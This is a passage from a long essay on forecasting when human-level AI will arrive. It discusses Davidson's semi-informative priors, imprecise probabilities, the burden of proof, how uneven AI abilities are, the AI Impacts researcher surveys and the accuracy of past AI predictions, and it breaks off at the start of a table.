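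Defenders of the principle reply that anyone who assigned unequal probabilities would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. That is a fair answer for the three doors. For dates, however, choosing any scale means taking a view on how long the wait will be. Giving equal probability to each tenfold span is more defensible only because people are unsure of even the rough length of the wait.

### Seventy failed years

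Forecasters know at least that people have been trying to build human-level AI for decades and haven't done it. Tom Davidson worked out what forecast this fact supports in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, and who learns each year only how much effort people have put into AI and whether they have succeeded. Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

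Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. His answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). By the same reasoning, the chance of success on the next attempt after N failures is 1 ÷ (N + 2). Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI by 2020, which gave him a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

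He rejected this result because in 1956 the rule would have led the isolated person to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. The figures also depend on how long an attempt lasts. If an attempt takes two years instead of one, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and if it takes a month, the chance rises to 99%. This is the same flaw as before, since Laplace had applied the principle of indifference to the yearly chance.

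Davidson therefore let the user choose the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. He called the resulting forecasts "semi-informative priors". A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering further evidence, and these priors contain a little information about how hard such projects usually are. If the first-trial probability is 1 in N and n years have failed, then

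chance that the next year succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure in each of the m years, and almost all the terms cancel. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means the isolated person saw an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

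By the end of 2026, people had been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop. The table gives the chance of success in the following ten years. The last column counts only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and so excludes earlier failures.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
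|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters much less than the first-trial probability, unless that probability is high. People have wanted to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, but they made very little technical progress in most of the years since. Counting all those years equally would put the chance for the next decade below 0.2% in every row. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years. For a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, adding those years reduces the chance for the next ten years from 2.6% to a little under 2%.

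The formula also shows that the failures are weak evidence. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 is now at 1 in 1,070 after seventy years of failure, so his low figure comes almost entirely from what he would have believed before anyone tried. Only someone who expected quick success in 1956 should learn much from the failures, and that person still ends up with the highest figure in the table.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

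Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from the record of comparable efforts. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had tried to build and eventually built, in a median time of 75 years. After allowing for having picked only successes, he took this to suggest about 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading. AI Impacts data on famous mathematical conjectures suggested 1 in 170. Perhaps two developments in history have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a limit of 1 in 130. He also tested the method on other ambitious projects. If fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, a first-trial probability above 1 in 100 would predict an implausible number of successes per decade.

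He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. The top of the range gives a chance of human-level AI six times as high as the bottom, so much uncertainty remains. But arguing about how often ambitious research succeeds is more useful than arguing about how ignorant we are.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, thought the approach useless because AGI has no clear "first trial". Treating each year of research as a lottery draw is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson answered by testing models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, and the chance for 2020 to 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two, because if early success was impossible, more of the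 probability has to fall in later decades. Replacing the yearly trials changes the answer less than changing the first-trial probability does.

### What the isolated person doesn't know

None of these figures depends on what AI systems have done. The isolated person would give the same 2.6% whether computers still couldn't play draughts or had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

In his full model, Davidson added information about effort. Instead of counting years, he counted each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had spent on AI. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so one year of AI research counted as about 2.5 ordinary years:

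ln(1.11) ÷ ln(1.043) ≈ 2.5

There are then 2.5 times as many past failures and coming attempts. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next ten years rises from 2.6% to 5.0%.

He also counted increases in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' time and 15% when counting computation. He combined the three, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and gave less weight to any version that implied a high probability of AGI before 2020. The result was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

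Spending has since grown faster than he cautiously assumed. His low estimate was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation. Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion, which was nearly correct.

The full model still contains no evidence about what AI can do. Davidson left readers to add that evidence and suggested ways to do it. A person convinced in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away could count the years through 2025 as failures in advance, which lowered Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Readers could also adjust their estimates toward expert surveys, Cotra's model, or their own conclusions from economic trends.

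The general method for adding evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose someone starts with a 5% chance that AGI arrives by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 19. She judges that AI had a 30% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 if AGI was going to arrive by 2036, and a 3% chance if it wasn't. These two figures are invented. A proof would then multiply her odds by ten, raising her probability to 34%. Someone who started at 0.9% and judged the evidence the same way would rise to about 8%.

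So the prior still matters after one striking piece of evidence, though less with each further piece. But she can't multiply by ten again for every other famous problem AI solved in the same year, because the results had largely the same causes. She also has to count opposing evidence, such as AI's failures at ordinary jobs.

Knowledge about AI can also lower the figure a great deal. Suppose someone is sure that three separate abilities are still missing after 64 years of trying, and that progress on each is independent of progress on the others. Under Laplace's rule, each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three arriving by then is 0.8%. Davidson warned that complete independence was an aggressive assumption. Larger training runs have improved many abilities at once, which suggests he was right to be wary.

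### Refusing to give a number

Some people would reject every percentage given so far as false precision. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the chances, as with dice or fire insurance, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for that. The arrival of the first human-level AI is a good example of Knight's uncertainty, because there are no earlier cases to count.

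In the same year, Keynes argued that some conclusions have probabilities that people can't put a number on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes. He still believed that evidence supports conclusions to some objective degree. Frank Ramsey, another Cambridge philosopher, replied that he couldn't perceive these degrees of support, and that people who claimed to perceive them disagreed with one another. He instead treated probability as the strength of one person's belief, which shows in the bets that person would accept.

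Philosophers who side with Keynes on numbers often use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief by a set of probability distributions, and so by a range such as 0.1 to 0.4 rather than a single number. Mahtani lists about a dozen versions of the idea, beginning with Keynes. Someone who accepts every first-trial probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and favours none of them, would say that the chance for the next ten years is between 0.9% and 5.6%. Ranges can distinguish states of mind that look the same when expressed as a single number. A coin tossed ten thousand times and a coin nobody has examined may both get 50%, but only the unexamined one would get a wide range.

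The standard reply is that people have to act, and their actions imply a number anyway. Suppose a government can spend $1 million now on a plan that will save $25 million if human-level AI arrives within ten years, and nothing if it doesn't. If the government cares only about the average cost, it should pay when the chance is above 4%. A range from 0.9% to 5.6% doesn't settle whether to pay. But a government that puts off the decision hasn't paid, which is what it would have done if it were convinced the chance was 1%.

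This reply proves less than people sometimes think, because one decision shows only whether the government acted as if the chance were above or below 4%, and a defender of ranges can say that either choice was reasonable. The pressure to use a single number comes from making many decisions. If the government pays for this plan and then rejects another that would be worthwhile at any chance above 2%, it has chosen the worse of the two. To avoid this, it has to act as if the chance were some particular number, though it doesn't have to believe that the number reflects anything beyond its own need to be consistent.

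When people use a range of probabilities, learning something true and relevant can also turn a precise belief into a vague one. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and also knows whether human-level AI will arrive within ten years. She truthfully says that the coin landed heads if it will and tails if it won't. Before she spoke, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now it has to equal the chance of human-level AI within ten years, so it is anywhere from 0.9% to 5.6%. Someone with a single probability for human-level AI would also revise the chance of heads, but it would still be a single number. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether changing the rule for learning, or allowing only certain sets of distributions, would prevent this.

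A sensible compromise for most readers of a timeline is to give one probability distribution and say how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions. Davidson does this by giving 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

### Who has to produce the evidence

People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive often also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky responded to the common reaction that human-level AI this century is such a wild idea that it needs extremely good arguments. He was writing about AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, for example, they compare it with all the other start-ups. The burden of proof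 is then the gap between the probability that the comparison suggests and the one she claims.

We can therefore say how heavy the burden is. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's report as one of his comparisons.

| By | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Factor by which evidence must multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
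| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous. Changing the odds eightfold takes real evidence, but far less than people demand for a claim they consider wild. A sceptic who starts from a much lower prior can demand more evidence, but then has to defend that prior.

Other comparisons make high probabilities harder to justify. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century would be the most important in history, largely because of AI. Humanity has existed for at least 500 centuries and may have millions ahead, so the chance for an average century is tiny. He replied that this century is clearly not average, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but he accepted that this left a gap of about a hundredfold. The steady economic growth of the last two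 hundred years also made him more doubtful that human-level AI would arrive before 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and in one model that extends this acceleration, growth becomes explosive by some point between 2043 and 2065.

He distrusted any rule that would dismiss every wild-sounding claim, because people who really did live in the most important century would use it to conclude that they didn't. This objection doesn't quite refute such a rule, since people who always deny that their own century is special will be right in nearly every century. Whether the rule is a good policy depends on how much harm the one mistake would do.

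In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander named a cruder way of shifting the burden. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wrote that people had applied it to AI timelines for years, reasoning that nobody had any idea when human-level AI would come, so there was no need to think about it.

He was replying to *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) by the economist Tyler Cowen, which was about the danger that AI will destroy humanity, not about dates. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start. He also suspected that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together.

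Alexander could find three arguments that Cowen might have meant, and all of them have counterparts in the debate about dates.

- **Base rates.** No earlier invention has destroyed humanity, so this one probably won't. Alexander answered that a dozen or so human-like species produced a cleverer successor, and in his telling the successor wiped out the older species each time. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other. The same is true of dates, where seventy years of failure and eleven successful technologies point in different directions.
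- **Counting scenarios.** There are a hundred possible outcomes and disaster is only one of them. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth and pointed out that nobody could make it safer by thinking up more harmless explanations for it. This is the principle of indifference with a badly chosen list. In a debate about dates, a person could make the next decade look negligible in the same way, by listing a thousand later years beside it.
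- **The null hypothesis.** Without proof, people should assume that nothing is happening. Early in 2020, according to Alexander, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule was that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and needs a specific reason to give any other figure. This works for his example, a statement made of nonsense words. It can't work for dates, as it couldn't for colours, because arrival before 2040, arrival between 2040 and 2100, and no arrival by 2100 can't all have a probability of 50%. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* made the safer point that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The lognormal example shows this effect.

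Cowen expected AI to overturn most existing arrangements and wrote that there was no "ongoing stasis" option to choose, so he is a poor example of someone who thinks that ignorance favours the status quo. But he did put the burden of proof on those who fear destruction, arguing in a podcast interview that he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that they need to make a more convincing case.

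His position has a reasonable version. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes many machine learning researchers as conservative about how much an abstract argument can establish without direct data. Such a researcher can doubt a long argument without claiming that uncertainty is safe. If the argument has nine steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, it has only a 13% chance of being right throughout.

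That objection is stronger against a detailed story of disaster than against an early date, because human-level AI could arrive in many ways and a forecast of its date doesn't have to specify one. A long delay also depends on a series of steps, since each year has to pass without human-level AI. If the chance of arrival is 2% each year, the chance of fifty years in a row without it is only 36%. If we instead assume a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and count seventy years of failure so far, the chance is 88%.

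## Whether human-level AI is one event, and whether it has happened

Forecasting a date for human-level AI means assuming that it will arrive at a particular time. It probably would have done so if researchers had built it by scanning a brain, as Bostrom thought they might, because an accurate emulation of a person can do whatever that person can do. Trained networks have instead picked up one ability after another, in an order nobody planned. Some researchers conclude from this that human-level AI has no single arrival date.

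### Uneven abilities

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged", a term from a 2023 field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. Sarma and colleagues set out the objection that a system may write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. If abilities stay this uneven, forecasters have no single scale to track and no agreed way to combine many scales into one, and each way of combining them gives a different date.

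Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at human expert level" is still a coherent threshold, which AI reaches when its weakest ability is as good as a human expert's. They concede that unevenness makes progress hard to interpret, since a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to the threshold or very far from it, depending on which domains remain.

That reply keeps the concept usable, but it makes the date depend on the hardest tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can now do half of all intellectual tasks as well as people, and that the share it can't do halves every three years. It would do 90% of tasks in 7 years, 99% in 17 years and 99.9% in 27 years. Forecasters who agree about all the facts could therefore give dates 20 years apart because they mean different things by "nearly all".

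Averaging scores across abilities doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning and memory, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Both models are now old, but a newer system's score could still be misleading. If the domains count equally, a system with perfect scores in nine of them and no long-term memory would score 90% and still be useless in most jobs.

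### Waves and tides

How far apart AI's abilities arrive is partly an empirical question. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares crashing waves, in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, with rising tides, in which it improves steadily at nearly everything. The researchers took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from people with experience in those jobs.

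They found mostly gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models from spring 2024 succeeded roughly 60% of the time, and models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 70% of the time. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time.

This weakens the case that AI reaches human level on different tasks at unrelated times, at least for text-based work. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models can attempt, so their result doesn't cover other work. But gradual improvement across many tasks doesn't supply a date any more than sudden jumps on particular tasks do, because someone still has to decide what success rate is high enough. That rate can't be 100%, since people make mistakes too. Suppose a working day consists of five such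 tasks and each succeeds or fails independently. At 70% per task, AI completes the whole day without a failure 17% of the time, and at 95% it does so 77% of the time. The real whole-day figures are probably higher, since failures tend to cluster in the same kinds of task.

### A boundary that is clear from a distance

Ord accepts that the boundary is vague but argues that the concept is still useful. In his Forethought essay, he imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. As they climb, the air gets hazy, then thick, then clear again, and they can't say exactly when they entered the cloud. They were still right to bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. The idea of being in the cloud helped them most while they were on the ground and least at the cloud's edge.

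The choice of definition matters more as human-level AI gets closer. The halving example gives three dates, 2033, 2043 and 2053. In 1950 these were 83, 93 and 103 years away, so the choice would hardly have affected Turing's forecast. In 2026 they are 7, 17 and 27 years away, and the last is almost four times as far off as the first. Part of the disagreement over definitions is therefore a result of progress, and it will probably get worse.

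### What AI researchers answer

The AI Impacts surveys of researchers are the best evidence of how much the wording matters. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. For the latest round, in December 2024, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses (10%), according to Portfolio. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

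Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. They do this for two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when they could do the same for every occupation.

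| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The organisers had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that people from the added venues held similar opinions, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift. The newest answers are also out of date, because they were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026 and predate nearly everything that has surprised forecasters since.

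### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The last column of the table is stranger than the dates. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. In any given year, then,

chance that FAOL has arrived ≥ chance that HLMI has arrived

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in all four survey rounds the researchers predicted it would come more than 50 years after HLMI.

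Both questions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, although Sarma and colleagues take FAOL to require economic deployment as well as ability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

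That final step seems the most likely cause. Full automation can't happen until the last occupation can be automated, and someone who has just pictured a specific occupation can't overlook that occupation. HLMI also has a last task, but nobody asked the respondents to picture it. If this is right, people who answered the HLMI question were thinking of most tasks rather than every task. Their dates would then be too early for HLMI as defined, but may be closer to when they expect human-level AI, which only has to do nearly all intellectual work.

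The format of the question also matters. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format. In a third approach, the organisers asked people how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human level since they started working in it, and extrapolated from the answers.

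| What the organisers asked in 2023 | Years until human level |
|---|---|
| HLMI, naming years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Progress in the respondent's own area, extrapolated | 19 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| HLMI, naming probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
| FAOL, both formats combined | 93 |

Changing only the format moved the HLMI date by 17 years, more than it moved between 2022 and 2023. Most of the respondents evidently had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. That supports Bostrom's view that nobody has a rigorous way to answer, and means no single year from the series deserves much weight. The direction of change is more trustworthy, because the organisers kept the wording nearly the same from round to round.

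Reports of the surveys usually give only the earlier date. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that omitting the FAOL answers had biased her headline figure. Tom Adamczewski later merged the two questions for the 2023 round. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, quotes his result that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On the AI Impacts site, Adamczewski rated himself only moderately confident that merging was an improvement. Merging stops people from choosing whichever date they like, but the average of two contradictory answers isn't necessarily nearer the truth than either one.

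### Has it already happened?

In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best AI of the time should already count as artificial general intelligence. One argument for this is that we consider people intelligent even though no individual can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and everyone has uneven abilities and makes mistakes. If a machine has to match only the breadth and competence of one capable person, the leading models arguably did so some time ago.

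A fair number of researchers agree. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of respondents said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The poll compared AI with one well-trained person, which is close to the standard just described.

Ord would set the bar a bit higher than the *Nature* piece did, though he agrees it is now debatable whether we are in the cloud. Alexander sets it at the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks AI falls short because it gets confused, doesn't take initiative, makes things up and has a poor grasp of its own situation. These are failures to use intelligence well over a long stretch of work, so a test made of separate questions would mostly miss them.

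The more basic reply is that matching one person is different from matching people in general. Bostrom was asking about machines that could take over the intellectual work of a whole society. AI that can do nearly all of that work had not arrived by early December 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and completed fewer than half of them, even though AI is unusually strong in that field.

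Still, the claim in *Nature* deserves consideration. If it is right, people solved the software problem within 26 years of Bostrom's essay, about half of the fifty years he wanted readers to take seriously. Sceptics can avoid that conclusion only by using a stricter standard for human-level AI, which they should then also apply to forecasts.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

Each standard leaves a different part of the software problem unsolved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 forecast included in the table, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They call this milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, they all expect it in 2027 unless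 companies or governments deliberately slow the work.

| Standard | What is still missing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, done as well as a trained person does them | Arguably nothing | 22% of polled researchers say it exists |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Judgement about which research is worth doing | Likely in 2027 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Also reliability and initiative over long periods, in fields with little feedback | 50% by 2034 |
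| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Also manual skill, and low cost | 50% by 2042 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply (FAOL) | The same as for HLMI | 50% by 2098 |

Different people made these forecasts, so definitions don't explain all the differences between rows. But the last two rows come from the same survey, and no real-world difference explains the 56 years between them.

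The requirement that machines be cheaper than people probably adds little time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs a hundred times as much as a human worker would match the worker's cost in a little over three years. Requiring manual skill could add far more time, since it may need learning methods and machines that don't exist yet.

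Some forecasters who seem to disagree are talking about different stages. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years. Genewein and colleagues doubt that there will be one great change and think a series of them is more likely.

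Betting on a date forces people to define their terms, but the definitions can still be unclear. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, using a definition from Metaculus. It required an AI to match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including professional sport, if necessary by designing robots to do it. A reader noticed that the Metaculus question measured the time since an earlier milestone, "weak AGI", whose definition was unclear, so superintelligence could arrive without anyone being able to tell who had won the bet.

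Forecasters who agreed on definitions would still disagree widely about the facts. Erdil and Kokotajlo were far apart in 2023 on an identically worded question, and so are many members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Differing definitions can explain most of the gap between someone who says that AGI is here and someone who expects it in the early 2030s, but they can't explain why one person expects AI to do nearly all office work by 2034 and another expects the same thing after 2050. Those two disagree about how hard the remaining parts of the software problem are.

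## How past forecasts have erred, early and late

For seventy years, people have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Forecasters have also made hundreds of smaller predictions about what AI would do next, and other people have begun to score them.

### The optimists

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Neither prediction had come true by its deadline, which was 1985 for Simon's and the 1990s at the latest for Minsky's.

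In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar mistake about radiology. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as a miss. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton judged the whole job by one task, reading scans, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

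A 1973 survey suggests that AI researchers as a group were less optimistic than these examples make them look. It asked when computers would show intelligence at adult human level, and the most common answer was "more than 50 years". MIRI considers the survey's sample more representative than those of other early surveys. The fifty years ended in 2023, so the answer was right, but it was also very safe because it covered any later date.

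### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace famous examples with a systematic collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the forecaster's year with a 50% chance if there was one, or the middle of the range if the forecaster gave a range.

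The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, but 21 of their 62 predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years from when they were made. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had added nothing detectable.

Twenty years is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. This explanation fits such dates better than a popular one, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, which failed when Armstrong and Sotala tested it. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters, and only 12 of those had chosen a date within five years of their own expected death.

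The similarity between expert and amateur predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Amateurs may also have taken their dates from experts, in which case the two groups would agree however much the experts knew.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed. The number of years between each prediction and the date it gave was distributed much as in the other groups, so they thought recent forecasts were likely to share the same errors. But a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so a 1990 forecast of "fifty years" could not have been among the 15. Similar distances also don't imply similar errors, since a forecast of "twenty years" could be badly wrong if made in 1965 and about right if made in 2010.

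AI Impacts (2015) rechecked and corrected the collection, deleting some entries. It objected to how Armstrong had read some statements. Someone who says that AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but taking the middle of the second person's range puts them fifty years apart. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

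The corrections didn't remove the main pattern, since people writing before and after 2000 still placed human-level AI a fairly similar number of years away. The six oldest predictions were an exception, as all of them were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only one time in 64, so the early optimism was real, at least among people who published a date.

People who think AI is near have more reason to say so publicly. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. It also found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for people working specifically on human-level AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The specialists' earlier date may reflect better knowledge, or just the fact that people choose a field partly because they think it will succeed.

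### Chess, thirty years later

In 1989, David Levy asked people who built chess programs when one would beat the human world champion. MIRI's notes break down the 43 answers he got.

| Predicted year | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
| 1998 to 2009 | 17 |
| 2010 to 2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

The median answer falls between 1998 and 2009, so the typical participant was off by at most twelve years, which is better than the usual account suggests. Guesses that were too early missed by no more than five years, but the latest guess missed by 59. Ray Kurzweil was among those who extended the trend instead and came very close.

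Simon and Newell had predicted the same event too early. In 1958 they had no trend to extend, so they had to guess how hard the problem was. The builders in 1989 had a trend, but most of them relied on their sense of the difficulty instead.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes.

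| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress on all four measures, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more each time. The same improvement in language models drove progress on all four, so the errors were not independent.

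The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They thought clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

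Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it probably hurt the superforecasters on AI, where the trend was steep. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

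### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The institute's newer panel has made the same kind of error. The table compares the panel's forecasts, and those of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025, with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that survey. The panel's forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and from its spring 2026 survey. The 2026 FrontierMath result comes from Todd.

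| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
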